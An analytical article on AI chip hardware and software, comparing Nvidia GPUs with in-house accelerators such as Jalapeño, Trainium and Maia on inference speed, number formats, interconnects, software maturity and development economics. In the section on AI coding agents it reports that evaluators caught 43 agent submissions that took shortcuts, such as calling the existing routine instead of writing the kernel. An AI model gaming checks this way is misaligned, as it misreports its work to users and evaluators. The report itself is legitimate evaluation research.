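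Part of the missing time is spent starting kernels. Conventional software runs thousands of them, one after another, and each must be set up and cleared away. Nvidia's CUDA graphs record the whole sequence and replay it with a single command, which reduces the host computer's work. But the kernels remain separate, and the GPU clears its on-chip working data between them, so one kernel must write its intermediate results to high-bandwidth memory and the next must read them back.

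More time goes to synchronisation. The GPUs share the work of each layer of the model and have to combine their results before starting the next, so they all wait for the slowest one. Each GPU also waits internally, because a conventional kernel loads its data, pauses until all of it has arrived, calculates, and pauses again.

Memory latency, the delay between a request for data and its arrival, can also keep a chip from using its full memory bandwidth. SemiAnalysis notes that the bandwidth of GPU memory has grown two- to threefold with each generation while latency has not improved. To use all of that bandwidth, a chip must always have outstanding requests for an amount of data equal to bandwidth multiplied by latency. If the latency were one microsecond (an invented figure), a GPU with 8 terabytes a second of bandwidth would need outstanding requests for 8 megabytes at all times. A small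 kernel may not need that much data in total. Faster memory makes this problem worse because the chip must request more data at once to use the added bandwidth.

Such delays add up quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that the model needs 1,000 kernels per token and each adds a delay of 2 microseconds. Each token then takes 2 milliseconds longer, and the speed falls from 3,047 tokens a second to about 430. If the GPU instead served a large batch, with 20 milliseconds of work at every step, the same delay would add only 10 per cent to the time per step. This is why GPUs do well on total throughput but badly on speed for one user.

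An experiment with different software on the same hardware supports this explanation. TileRT, an open-source program, compiles all the steps for generating a token into one kernel that stays on the GPU. Some groups of threads move data while others calculate or communicate, so much of the waiting overlaps with useful work. TileRT ran GLM-5 with eight-bit weights, which doubles the data read for each token to 42 gigabytes and halves the ceiling to about 1,520 tokens a second. On eight B200s it reached 494 tokens a second, almost a third of the ceiling and 3.6 times the best conventional eight-bit result. But it could serve only one request at a time, and its developers have to do substantial work for each new model. SemiAnalysis thinks that specialised chips can avoid some of the overhead that TileRT has to overlap with other work.

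### Number formats

Chips can work faster on shorter numbers, but the gain varies widely. Going from eight bits to four multiplies peak speed by almost four on Jalapeño, three on Blackwell Ultra and two on Maia 200, but does not change it on Trainium3. These differences are large enough to reverse a ranking. Jalapeño is a third faster than Maia 200 at four bits, but Maia 200 is almost 50 per cent faster at eight.

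Nvidia's specifications can also mislead because they give two speeds for each format. The dense speed applies to ordinary matrices, while the sparse speed assumes that the weights contain zeros in a fixed pattern, which the hardware can skip. Most models lack this pattern, and Patel, Nishball and Chu (2025), in *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive*, doubt that any customer will use the equivalent feature of Trainium3. The next table divides each peak speed by the chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 watts for Blackwell Ultra.

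| | Jalapeño | Blackwell Ultra, dense | Blackwell Ultra, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-bit peak, quadrillion operations a second | 13.4 | 15 | 20 |
| Four-bit, trillion operations per joule | 19.1 | 10.7 | 14.3 |
| Eight-bit peak, quadrillion operations a second | 3.4 | 5 | 10 |
| Eight-bit, trillion operations per joule | 4.9 | 3.6 | 7.1 |

On dense matrices, Jalapeño does 1.8 times as many operations per joule as Blackwell Ultra at four bits and 1.4 times as many at eight. Tom's Hardware compared Jalapeño's speeds with an eight-bit figure of 10 quadrillion operations per second for Blackwell Ultra, which Nvidia's table lists as sparse. A reader who used that figure would wrongly conclude that Nvidia's chip was more efficient at eight bits.

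Jalapeño's advantage is much smaller against Nvidia's newest generation. Shan and colleagues put each processor die in a Rubin GPU at 17.5 quadrillion dense four-bit operations a second, using 900 to 1,150 watts. That is 15 to 19 trillion operations per joule, so Rubin in its low-power setting is about as efficient as Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues also attribute the 13.4 quadrillion figure to the revised version of Jalapeño, whereas the August benchmarks ran on the first version.

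Memory bandwidth limits how fast a chip can generate replies, so peak operations per joule is the wrong measure for that stage. Jalapeño has 22 terabytes a second of bandwidth per kilowatt of rated power, almost four times Blackwell Ultra's 5.7. Part of this difference comes from timing rather than design, because Jalapeño uses HBM4, the newest generation of high-bandwidth memory, while Blackwell Ultra uses the older HBM3E.

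Four-bit formats also differ between chips. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so chips store a shared scale factor with each block of numbers. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finely adjustable scale. MXFP4, the open standard that Jalapeño and Trainium3 use, has blocks of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of two, so its rounding errors are larger. Nvidia reports that NVFP4 often comes within about 1 per cent of eight-bit accuracy. A developer may have to adapt a model more carefully to get similar quality from MXFP4. Jalapeño still matched Nvidia's chips on the one test of answer quality that Shan and colleagues describe, a set of school-level mathematics problems.

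Trainium3 can also benefit from four-bit weights without fast four-bit arithmetic. It can store the weights in four bits, then expand them to eight on the chip for calculation. The memory then carries about twice as many weights per second, and that rate limits how fast the model writes replies. The lack of fast four-bit arithmetic still slows Trainium3 on prompts, where arithmetic is the limit. Together with the memory figures, this method explains much of how Trainium3, with a sixth of GB300's peak four-bit speed, could keep up with it on a four-bit model.

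### Links between chips

Large models need many chips, and most recent ones place heavy demands on the links between them. In a mixture-of-experts model such as Amazon's Ergo, many layers contain separate subnetworks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Xie and colleagues report that Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights and sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, plus one that all tokens share. In four-bit form the weights take up about 550 gigabytes, roughly twice the memory of a Blackwell Ultra, so the experts sit on different chips. In each of these layers, every token's data has to travel to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results have to come back before the next layer can start. The destinations are known only once the model is running.

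Spreading the experts over more chips also helps with the memory limit. Suppose each chip serves 40 users. A group of 8 chips then has 320 tokens to process at each step, and each expert receives 10 on average. A group of 72 chips has 2,880 tokens, or 90 for each expert, so a chip does nine times as much work each time it reads an expert's weights. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen named Nvidia's move from 8 to 72 linked GPUs as a main cause of a roughly fourteenfold fall in the cost of running large models.

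Nvidia achieves this with NVLink, a network of switches through which each GPU can reach any of the other 71 at full speed. Amazon wired each Trainium2 chip directly to its neighbours, without switches, in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid with the ends of each row joined, called a torus. Google built its TPU racks the same way and used optical switches to connect one block of 64 chips to another.

A torus saves the cost and power of the switches and works well when chips mostly exchange data with their neighbours, but expert traffic can go to any chip. In a 4 × 4 × 4 torus, a message crosses three links on average and six at most, so it uses about three times as much link capacity on average as a direct connection would. Trainium2's links carry 640 gigabytes a second out of each chip, which leaves at most about 210 for traffic to random destinations, compared with 900 for a Blackwell GPU. Trainium2's true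 figure is lower because the links in one of the three directions run at half speed.

| System | Arrangement | Chips in the domain | Link speed per chip, each way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trainium2 | Torus | 64 | 640 GB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | NVLink switches | 72 | 900 GB/s |
| Trainium3 | Amazon's switched network | 64 or 144 | 1,200 GB/s |
| Maia 200 | Direct links in groups of four, then Ethernet switches | 6,144 | 1,400 GB/s |
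| Jalapeño | Ethernet switches | 128 in a rack, 2,048 in all | 600 GB/s in the rack, 200 GB/s beyond |

Amazon added switches with Trainium3. Patel, Nishball and Chu explain that a switched network serves mixture-of-experts models faster and delivers more performance per dollar. The first version is somewhat of a compromise because the larger switches were not ready, and a message in the 144-chip system can take four hops. Amazon can install larger switches later without replacing the chips.

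Microsoft and OpenAI use Ethernet, the standard data-centre networking technology, which many suppliers sell. Splitting a single matrix between chips creates the heaviest traffic, which Microsoft keeps on the direct links within each group of four chips. OpenAI similarly reserves its fastest links for traffic within the rack. Shan and colleagues estimate that this network accounts for only about 10 per cent of Jalapeño's total system cost, a small premium for being able to run much larger models later. The configurations they describe used 8 and 32 chips, so how well 2,048 work together is not yet known.

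More links do not help every workload. TileRT set its single-user record on one server with eight B200s, beating the 72-GPU GB300, because a single user's tokens gain little from the larger group. Even with good links, mixture-of-experts models leave more of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused than dense models do. Amazon expects carefully written training code to reach about 60 per cent of Trainium3's sixteen-bit peak on dense models, but only about 40 per cent on mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek's.

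### The case for specialised designs

In a GPU, any core can read any part of the memory through one shared system. This is convenient for programmers, but the paths are long and the cores compete for them, which causes delays. OpenAI's engineers blamed these delays for much of the gap between theoretical and actual speed, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026). To reduce them, they divided OpenAI's Jalapeño chip into 64 slices, each with its own cores and its own share of the high-bandwidth memory. A core reads its local share over a short, uncontested path. A special network handles the common operations in which all the cores combine their results, and a slower general network carries everything else.

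The design depends on putting each weight and each part of the conversation record next to the core that will use it. This is feasible for language models because their communication follows a few known patterns. The cores also fetch data in advance instead of following a fixed schedule, which reduces waiting but makes performance harder to predict. OpenAI relies on AI to find good arrangements for each model, which would be tedious for people to do.

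Jalapeño's matrix unit is also easier to fill. Like the TPU's, it is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which the weights stay in place while other data flows past them. A large grid is used inefficiently when a matrix does not fit it. For example, a matrix with 129 columns needs two passes through a grid 128 columns wide, which wastes almost half of the multipliers' work. Shan and colleagues say that TPUs and Trainium are prone to this, but that Jalapeño supports smaller shapes. Trainium3 partly avoids the problem because its large eight-bit array can act as four smaller ones.

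On DeepSeek R1, Jalapeño's fastest speed for one user was 4.1 times that of GB300. Its memory bandwidth per chip is only 1.9 times as high, so a further factor of about two must come from elsewhere. The likely cause is a design with lower delays, though a difference in the number of chips running the model could account for some of it. OpenAI calculates that the memory bandwidth of a full Jalapeño rack would allow 1,000 to 2,000 tokens a second for each user without speculative decoding, but acknowledges that the real system falls well short.

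Amazon addresses the same problem by moving data more efficiently. Every transfer from memory has a fixed set-up time, which matters more the smaller the transfer. If the set-up takes as long as moving 64 kilobytes, a 64-kilobyte transfer achieves half the full bandwidth and a one-megabyte transfer achieves 94 per cent. Chen and colleagues attribute Trainium3's strength on small transfers, noted earlier, to dedicated engines that generate the instructions for each transfer in hardware. Small transfers are common when a model is spread over many chips and each holds only a small piece of every matrix.

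Trainium3 also has separate cores for communication. On Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs, the same cores handle arithmetic and communication, so programmers must decide how many to assign to each. Another addition lets Trainium3 find the tokens for each expert wherever they are in memory, without first sorting them into groups. *AWS re:Invent 2025*, a summary of a talk at Amazon's conference, reports that Anthropic's kernels reached 60 per cent of the matrix unit's peak on Trainium2 and over 90 per cent on Trainium3, but these were showcase kernels, and whole models reach a lower share of the peak.

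### Which disadvantages are permanent?

Designing a chip in-house does not in itself make the hardware slower. Jalapeño's processor die is about the same size as one of Rubin's and is made with the same TSMC process. It has 77 per cent of the Rubin die's four-bit speed and uses 61 to 78 per cent as much power. High-bandwidth memory has the same basic latency whoever designs the processor, and OpenAI bought faster memory than Nvidia did.

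Most of the weaknesses of earlier in-house chips were design choices, and later generations have corrected many of them. Amazon replaced the torus network and raised memory bandwidth by 70 per cent between Trainium2 and Trainium3. Google's TPU 8i adds the four-bit circuits that TPUv7 lacks. For Trainium4, NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3* lists targets of at least six times Trainium3's four-bit speed and four times its memory bandwidth, or about 15 quadrillion operations a second and 20 terabytes a second. That four-bit speed would only equal Blackwell Ultra's, while a Rubin GPU with two dies reaches 35 quadrillion. Schilling's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4* (2026) reports that Amazon has since raised its targets.

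Nvidia has made similar corrections. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, requires many exponentials, and Blackwell calculated them too slowly to keep its matrix units busy. Nvidia doubled the speed of these calculations in Blackwell Ultra. It also raised the chip's four-bit speed by half in exchange for lower speed in other formats, including eight-bit integers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* (2025).

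Specialisation carries a lasting risk because designers must fix the balance between matrix units, other arithmetic units, memory and links long before a chip enters service. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen warn that some units will then sit idle while others limit the chip's speed. GPUs face this risk too, but they have more general-purpose circuits to fall back on, and developers often design new models to suit them. In-house designers have responded in opposite ways. OpenAI chose one balanced chip for every stage of inference and switches off the parts each stage does not need. Amazon has added a separate system, Trainium3SR, which relies on fast on-chip memory to write replies with little delay.

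A chip tuned to its first users may also suit others badly. Amazon's Trainium3 has twice the eight-bit speed of Trainium2 but the same sixteen-bit speed. That was fine for Anthropic, which has the skill to train models in eight bits. Patel, Nishball and Chu point out that the average developer can train only in sixteen bits and so would gain no arithmetic speed from the newer chip. Amazon will meet more such customers when it starts to sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud.

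## Why does the software take longer than the chip?

OpenAI took nine months to get from an initial design to the tape-out of its first chip. Amazon launched the first Trainium in 2020 but took until October 2026 to release software that lets ordinary PyTorch code run on Trainium much as it does on a GPU. PyTorch is the open-source framework in which most AI researchers write their models. Work on a chip's design ends at tape-out, but work on its software continues for as long as model designs and PyTorch change and users find faults.

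### From PyTorch to the chip

A researcher writes a model in Python as a series of operations on arrays of numbers, such as multiplying two matrices or taking the exponential of every element. *KernelGenBench* (Zang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) counts more than 900 of these operations in PyTorch, and each needs a kernel for the chip in use.

In eager mode, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it, so the researcher can print an intermediate result or stop halfway. For each operation, PyTorch looks up the right kernel for the chip and starts it. In compiled mode, a compiler first gathers many operations, merges some of them so that intermediate results stay on the chip, and translates them into the chip's instructions. Engineers still write the most important kernels by hand, because compilers often miss the fastest version. If the model runs on several chips, a communication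 library combines their partial results. At the lowest level, the driver reserves memory, loads the program and starts it.

| Layer | Nvidia's GPUs | Trainium |
|---|---|---|
| Framework support | Built into PyTorch | TorchNeuron, in public beta since October 2026 |
| Compiler | Nvidia's compilers, and the open-source language Triton | Neuron compiler |
| Kernels | cuBLAS for matrix arithmetic, cuDNN for other neural-network operations, and many by outside developers | Kernels by Amazon and its customers, many in the Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI) |
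| Communication | NCCL | Neuron's own library |
| Driver | CUDA driver | Neuron driver |

Nvidia launched CUDA in 2006 and has been adding to it ever since, while the owner of a new chip has to build or adapt every layer of software. When a researcher multiplies two matrices on a GPU, PyTorch can call cuBLAS, which Nvidia's engineers have already tuned. On a new chip, somebody first has to write the kernel, the program that carries out the multiplication. *NKI-Agent* (Tang, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes this work on the first Trainium. The programmer cuts the matrices into tiles with a fixed dimension of 128, copies each tile from high-bandwidth memory into a 24-megabyte store on the chip, and sends it to one of four specialised engines. The running totals collect in another small memory, and the programmer has to copy the result back from there. CUDA instead divides the work among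 thousands of threads, so engineers cannot translate a CUDA kernel line by line.

Amazon could build on some shared work. PyTorch's developers have added official connection points for new hardware. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Bshara, Hundt and colleagues, 2026) explains how Amazon used them to make Trainium a standard PyTorch device. In the simplest case, a researcher changes one line of code to send the model to Trainium.

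Code that runs may still run slowly. TorchNeuron's compiled mode must recompile the model for each new input shape, according to PyTorchKR's *AWS, Trainium을 CUDA처럼 PyTorch 장치로 쓰는 네이티브 백엔드 TorchNeuron 공개* (2026), a Korean account of the release. Amazon and Hugging Face, which maintains widely used model libraries, therefore urge users to pad their inputs to fixed lengths. If a 5,000-token prompt were padded to 8,192 tokens, 39 per cent of the resulting input would be filler. Varying lengths can also slow more mature software. When the maintainers of SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, stopped it from compiling separately for different context lengths, throughput rose by 27 per cent in a test that Quilici and colleagues describe.

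### Why popularity makes CUDA better

Most AI researchers use Nvidia's GPUs, so they find CUDA's faults, write kernels for it and design models that run well on it. All of this makes CUDA more attractive to the next researcher.

AMD's software has fewer users to find its faults. Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026) recall in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* that their research firm, SemiAnalysis, submitted more bug reports on it than anyone else for many months. A platform with many demanding customers would not rely so heavily on a research firm for this. Some faults appear only under heavy use. Several of AMD's kernels used 32-bit numbers to locate data in memory, which works until the stored conversation records pass 2 or 4 gigabytes. Beyond that, a kernel can read the wrong data without reporting an error. Nvidia's software had serious faults too, including one that crashed five of seven AgentX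 runs, but far more people are looking for them.

Outside developers also tend to write for Nvidia first. vLLM, another open-source serving program, had separate versions of the model MiniMax M3 for Nvidia's and AMD's chips. Only the Nvidia version supported one form of speculative decoding, and vLLM failed to start if an AMD user turned that feature on. Developers also neglect Nvidia's older chips, such as Hopper. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes Hopper's poor results on Kimi K3 to a lack of tuned kernels, which nobody was working on. Hopper had served the earlier DeepSeek R1 well for years because engineers kept improving its kernels for that model.

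Quilici and colleagues compared Nvidia's chips with AMD's MI355X on several models, and the results varied far too much for hardware alone to explain. With both companies' chips running SGLang, Nvidia's were more than 20 times better on Qwen3.5 at 90 tokens per second per user. On GLM-5.3, they were up to five times more cost-efficient at 150 tokens per second per user. But with AMD's own serving software, the MI355X outperformed Nvidia's GB300 per dollar over part of the range on both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. Most AI labs don't want to use that software because it lacks too many features, so AMD's best results are better than what most customers would get. The study did not include in-house chips, but they depend on the same kinds of software and usually have fewer outside developers than AMD.

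Models also adapt to popular hardware. Sara Hooker argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that research ideas often win because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than the alternatives. One of Hooker's examples is deep neural networks, whose main ideas were decades old before GPUs made them practical. A researcher who tries a design that runs slowly on a GPU has good reason to drop it, even if another chip would run it well. Other chip makers must then support the designs that survive. Meta's Muse Spark Open, designed around GPUs, was one of the models on which Google's TPUv7 did not lead.

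### Trainium's slow start

Amazon's chips began with few users and poor software, and each problem made the other worse. Business Insider's *Inside Amazon's Struggle to Crack Nvidia's AI-Chip Dominance* cites confidential Amazon documents from 2024, in which staff calculated that the company's largest cloud customers had used Trainium only 0.5 per cent as much as they used Nvidia's GPUs the previous year. The figure for Inferentia, Amazon's line of inference chips, was 2.7 per cent. The staff wrote that Neuron, Amazon's counterpart to CUDA, "prevents migration from NVIDIA CUDA", and they expected only modest adoption until Neuron improved.

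Low usage of Amazon's chips does not prove that software was the cause. Amazon replied that GPU usage was bound to be large because it had been adding GPUs to its cloud for a decade. Some customers also complained about Inferentia's speed and cost. The GPU shortage is better evidence, because some of Amazon's largest customers refused to use its own chips even when it did not have enough Nvidia chips to meet demand.

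Meta, Netflix and other companies would not even consider using Trainium to train models because it lacked support for fully sharded data parallel training. This method divides a model's weights, and the extra data that training needs, among many chips. In a common set-up, training takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs 1,120 gigabytes, far more than any single chip has. Divided among 64 chips, that comes to 17.5 gigabytes each.

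Amazon did offer a version of sharded training, but through a separate add-on called PyTorch/XLA. Chen and Patel (2026) write in *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* that researchers disliked PyTorch/XLA because it recorded operations to run later as a group and had no proper eager mode, in which each operation runs immediately. It also did not support PyTorch's standard tools for spreading work across chips, so users had to insert special commands and relearn how to write a training loop. In December 2025, Amazon's cloud division announced that it would replace PyTorch/XLA with TorchNeuron, which supports the standard version of sharded training (AWS, 2025). The public beta came about two and a half years after Amazon's staff had recorded the request, and Amazon released two new generations of the chip in that time.

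The complaints continued. According to an internal Amazon document from July 2025, the AI developer Cohere found that Trainium 1 and 2 performed worse than Nvidia's H100 and that access to them was unreliable. Amazon had told Semafor in March 2025 that every chip it delivered had customers waiting. Both accounts can be true, because one very large customer took most of the chips. *An exclusive tour of Amazon's Trainium lab*, daily.dev's summary of a TechCrunch report, puts the total deployed at 1.4 million, with Anthropic's Claude running on more than 1 million of them, or over 70 per cent.

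Anthropic had unusual reasons to put up with weak software. Amazon had invested about \$4 billion in the company by 2024, and the deal required Anthropic to use Amazon's chips. Anthropic also employs engineers who can write their own kernels. SemiAnalysis argues that large customers like Anthropic mattered more to the growth of Amazon's chip business than advanced software did. These customers also influence which software Amazon develops first. Trainium3 has eight cores, which kernel experts at Amazon and Anthropic wanted to program individually or in pairs, while most researchers wanted to treat all eight as one device. SemiAnalysis reported in December 2025 that Amazon did not plan to support the eight-core option until mid-2026.

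### Why inference is easier to port

SemiAnalysis found that even the first Trainium, despite its name, was better at running language models than at training them. Chen and Patel attribute the general pattern to how often models change. A model in service changes slowly, so engineers can tune a limited set of kernels and use them for months. Researchers developing a model, however, try many variations of a design, any of which may need an operation that nobody has written for the chip. Training also needs a gradient for each operation to show how to adjust the weights, and calculating that gradient usually requires a separate kernel. An error in these calculations can damage a model gradually and go unnoticed for weeks.

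The savings from a cheaper chip are also much larger for inference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that porting a model costs \$40,000 in engineering time and that the new chip is 30 per cent cheaper to use. A company that spends \$50 million a year on serving the model saves \$15 million. A researcher who spends \$20,000 on a single experiment saves \$6,000, which does not cover the cost of porting. The risk of delays and unexpected results also discourages switching. Snowflake, a large Amazon cloud customer, trained its Arctic model on Nvidia's chips because its engineers had designed it on CUDA. Its chief executive told Business Insider that switching could have unexpected outcomes.

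By October 2026 Trainium had become a realistic choice for training as well. After trying Trainium3 for a couple of weeks, Chen and Patel called the experience great and preferred Amazon's profiler, a tool that shows where a program spends its time, to Nvidia's and AMD's. But they also ran into a couple of bugs and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem". A month later, after Trainium3 beat GB300 on cost in AgentX, Chen and colleagues wrote that software was no longer a huge challenge. The later judgement was based on inference with a model that Amazon had prepared for the test, so the earlier one is more relevant to a researcher with a new design.

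### Nvidia's software keeps improving

Nvidia's new chips also arrive before their software is ready. UncoverAlpha's *AI compute*, an investor newsletter that cites SemiAnalysis, reports that GB200 NVL72 began shipping in February 2025 but in May still gave no more performance per dollar than the older H100. By July it gave 1.5 times as much, mainly because of better software, and SemiAnalysis expected 2.7 times by the end of the year. A rival that used GB200's May performance as its target would have aimed much too low.

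The gains continued in 2026, and many came from code that has little to do with arithmetic. In long coding sessions, the serving software used to convert the whole conversation into tokens again at every turn. Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM now converts only the changed part, which cut the average time from 185 to 11 milliseconds in one AgentX test. Developers also stopped SGLang from copying prompt data that the receiving GPU never used, which raised output speed per user by 18 per cent on GB300. Nvidia's Dynamo, which assigns requests to GPUs, produced 22 per cent more output at high load after its developers grouped some of its record-keeping. These gains came from different models and settings, so they cannot simply be multiplied together.

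Other chip makers can use part of this work. Amazon ran Trainium3's AgentX entry on vLLM, so it can benefit from improvements to how vLLM schedules requests and stores conversations. Hardware-specific parts still need separate work. For example, AMD's software long lacked a command for copying many blocks of memory at once, so moving conversation records from the GPU to cheaper memory was inefficient.

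### Can AI coding agents close the gap?

Kernels seem well suited to AI coding agents because a compiler and tests can check every attempt. *Nvidia’s real moat was never the chips. AI has started rewriting it* (The Next Web, August 2026) presents coding agents and the shift to inference as the first credible threats to CUDA's advantage.

The best evidence for Trainium is a study by Tang and colleagues at Amazon. They asked AI models to write kernels for 150 tasks, ranging from single operations to whole components of a model, and tested the kernels on first-generation Trainium chips. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 6 per cent of the tasks in one attempt without tools. When it could compile its code, run it and read the errors over up to ten rounds, it solved 77 per cent of all the tasks and 74 per cent of the hardest ones.

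The score without tools is probably low because models have little public Trainium code to learn from. In one example, an agent began by calling a matrix function that does not exist. It then corrected the function, the tile shape and the running total in turn as the compiler and tests rejected its attempts. CUDA's popularity gives Nvidia an advantage when AI writes the code too, but feedback from the chip can make up for much of it. A success rate of 77 per cent is useful, but if a model needed 20 new kernels, human engineers would still have to write about five. The study did not measure speed, and a correct kernel can be too slow to use.

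Zang and colleagues did measure speed. They gave agents 30 minutes for each of 210 operations on Nvidia's A100, and accepted a kernel only if it passed every test. The agents wrote in Triton, which many kinds of chip support. The table shows the results for two agents, both using Claude Opus 4.6. A speed of 1 means the agent's kernels ran as fast as the existing ones. The average covers only the kernels each agent got right.

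| Existing kernels | Claude Code: correct | Claude Code: speed | AKO4all: correct | AKO4all: speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's standard operations | 92% | 0.86 | 91% | 1.00 |
| vLLM | 68% | 1.02 | 64% | 1.62 |
| Nvidia's cuBLAS | 94% | 0.51 | 84% | 0.61 |

The agents' kernels could match ordinary kernels and sometimes beat vLLM's, but they ran at little more than half the speed of the library that Nvidia's experts have tuned for years. The agents also did not transfer reliably to other chips. An agent called AutoKernel solved 87 per cent of 110 standard operations on Nvidia's hardware but only 25 per cent on a chip from the Chinese company Iluvatar CoreX. Zang and colleagues tested six platforms but left two anonymous, and none of the four they named was an in-house chip.

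Kernels written by specialised AI agents cost far less than an engineer's time. The agents used about 5 million tokens for each kernel they got right, which Zang and colleagues consider expensive. But the whole study used 15 billion tokens and cost about \$20,000, so at its average price a working kernel cost roughly \$7.

Checking the kernels is harder. Zang and colleagues caught 43 submissions that took shortcuts, such as calling the existing routine instead of replacing it. One of their three checks worked only on Nvidia's hardware because the other platforms had no equivalent profiling tools. *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (2026), a survey of the field, also concludes that progress depends on more reliable evaluation.

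Agents are already helping Nvidia's competitors. Chen and Patel credit them with speeding up Amazon's software work, and Amazon Science's *The science behind TorchNeuron, Amazon’s new PyTorch backend for AWS Trainium chips* (2026) describes an evaluation process driven by AI agents. Nvidia also uses agents, as it did in responding to Google's AgentX results. Its rivals probably gain more at first, because they have many missing kernels to write and working examples to follow. Both studies date from July, and stronger models have come out since, so agents may now do better on speed. The evidence so far supports the claim that agents greatly reduce the work of getting models running on a new chip, which is narrower than The Next Web's claim. Agents have not been shown to write kernels for new chips that match Nvidia's best.

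Agents also need chips to test their work on. A single run of Tang and colleagues' 150 tasks took about 20 hours on Trainium hardware. Amazon has plenty of capacity for this, and according to Chen and Patel it devotes up to 80,000 cores to automated quality control. A company whose first chip is still at the factory has to rely on far slower simulators, so much of the tuning has to wait until the chips arrive.

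## How do development time, volume and cost count against in-house programmes?

A company that designs its own chip spends most of the development money before it knows how useful the chip will be, and recovers that money only by installing the chip in large numbers. Nvidia has the same costs, but it sells each design to many buyers and releases a new one every year. Google and Amazon have enough work for their chips to justify the expense. Microsoft, Meta and Tesla have each had a chip that was late, suited to the wrong models, or cancelled.

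### From specification to mass deployment

Engineers first specify which models the chip should run well, its memory and its number formats. They write the circuits as code, simulate them to find errors, and lay them out on the die. After tape-out, the factory needs several months to make the first samples. Engineers test these and often send back a corrected design before mass production builds up. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* puts the design stage alone at one and a half to two years for a typical custom chip.

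OpenAI's Jalapeño shows how the development stages add up. The dates below come from OpenAI and from Shan and colleagues, and those marked "about" are calculated from the durations these sources give.

| Stage | Date | Months from the start |
|---|---|---|
| First hiring and design work | Mid-2024 | 0 |
| First circuit code | About February 2025 | 7 |
| Tape-out | November 2025 | 16 |
| First chips in the laboratory | About May 2026 | 22 |
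| First benchmark results | August 2026 | 25 |
| First systems in data centres | End of 2026 (planned) | 29 |
| Most of the production | End of 2027 (planned) | 41 |

OpenAI's advertised nine months run from the first circuit code to tape-out, according to ServeTheHome's report on the company's conference talk. That is less than a quarter of the time from the start of the programme to volume production.

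Meta's newest chips are on a similar schedule after tape-out. 杨 reports in *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* (September 2026, in Chinese) that the first 12 samples of the MTIA 450 arrived on 1 September. Their measured performance was within 2 to 3 per cent of the simulations, and they ran one of Meta's own models on the first day. Even so, Meta expected months of debugging and planned to put the chip into data centres in the first half of 2027. It expected to finish designing the next chip, the MTIA 500, in about October 2026 and to install it at the end of 2027, about 14 months later.

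Because a chip takes two years to design, engineers have to guess which models people will be running when it arrives and for several years afterward. OpenAI began work on Jalapeño a few months before it released its first reasoning model, which writes out long chains of intermediate steps. Most Jalapeño chips will enter service more than three years after the project began. Coding agents with very long prompts have since changed the balance between reading prompts and writing output again.

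Two early chips show how a wrong guess during development can keep a chip from being widely used. Microsoft developed its first AI chip, Maia 100, in 2019 for image processing, and in mid-2025 it was reportedly still only testing the chip internally, according to The Decoder. Meta began its first MTIA in 2020 and planned a full rollout for 2022. By then the chip looked less viable, and Meta decided not to use it widely, according to Joshi's *Meta AI Chip Targeted Recommenders*.

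Nvidia has to guess as well, but developers tend to fit new models to its GPUs, and it develops several generations in parallel, so it can correct a mistake within about a year. Meta has tried to reduce how far ahead it must guess by releasing a chip roughly every six months. *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September* (Stanciuc, 2026) contrasts this with the annual pace common elsewhere, and Meta's head of chips, Yee Jiun Song, acknowledged to CNBC that it was unusual for any chip team (Tech Brew, 2026). Frequent releases keep the hardware closer to current models but leave each design less time to recover its development cost.

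### How many chips pay for a design?

Suppose that a company installs N of its own chips and each does r times as much useful work as a GPU. Together they replace r × N GPUs. At a price of P each, those GPUs would have cost r × N × P. The company instead pays a fixed development cost, F, and a unit cost, C, for every chip. The two bills are equal when

F + N × C = r × N × P

and solving for N gives the break-even volume:

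N = F ÷ (r × P − C)

The denominator is the saving on each chip. The table uses invented but plausible numbers: a development cost of \$1 billion, a GPU price of \$40,000 and a unit cost of \$15,000.

| r, useful work relative to a GPU | GPU spending each chip replaces | Saving per chip | Break-even volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | \$40,000 | \$25,000 | 40,000 |
| 0.8 | \$32,000 | \$17,000 | about 59,000 |
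| 0.5 | \$20,000 | \$5,000 | 200,000 |
| 0.4 | \$16,000 | \$1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.375 or less | \$15,000 or less | none | never |

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has asked why anyone would build a chip that is no better than one they can buy, TechSpot reports. In this example the reason is to save money, since a chip half as good as the GPU (r = 0.5) still breaks even at 200,000 units. But the break-even volume more than triples as r falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and below 0.375 each additional chip adds to the loss.

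Companies rarely publish F, but *Meta’s Infrastructure Team Needs A Culture Reset* (Ma, Xie and Martin-Prin, 2026) gives two partial figures. Meta paid more than \$2.5 billion for Rivos, a chip start-up. Among other things, the purchase let Meta manage manufacturing and testing without a partner such as Broadcom. Ma and colleagues think Meta could have built a team to do that from scratch for perhaps \$100 million a year or more. If one chip had to earn back \$2.5 billion, its break-even volume at r = 0.8 would be about 147,000.

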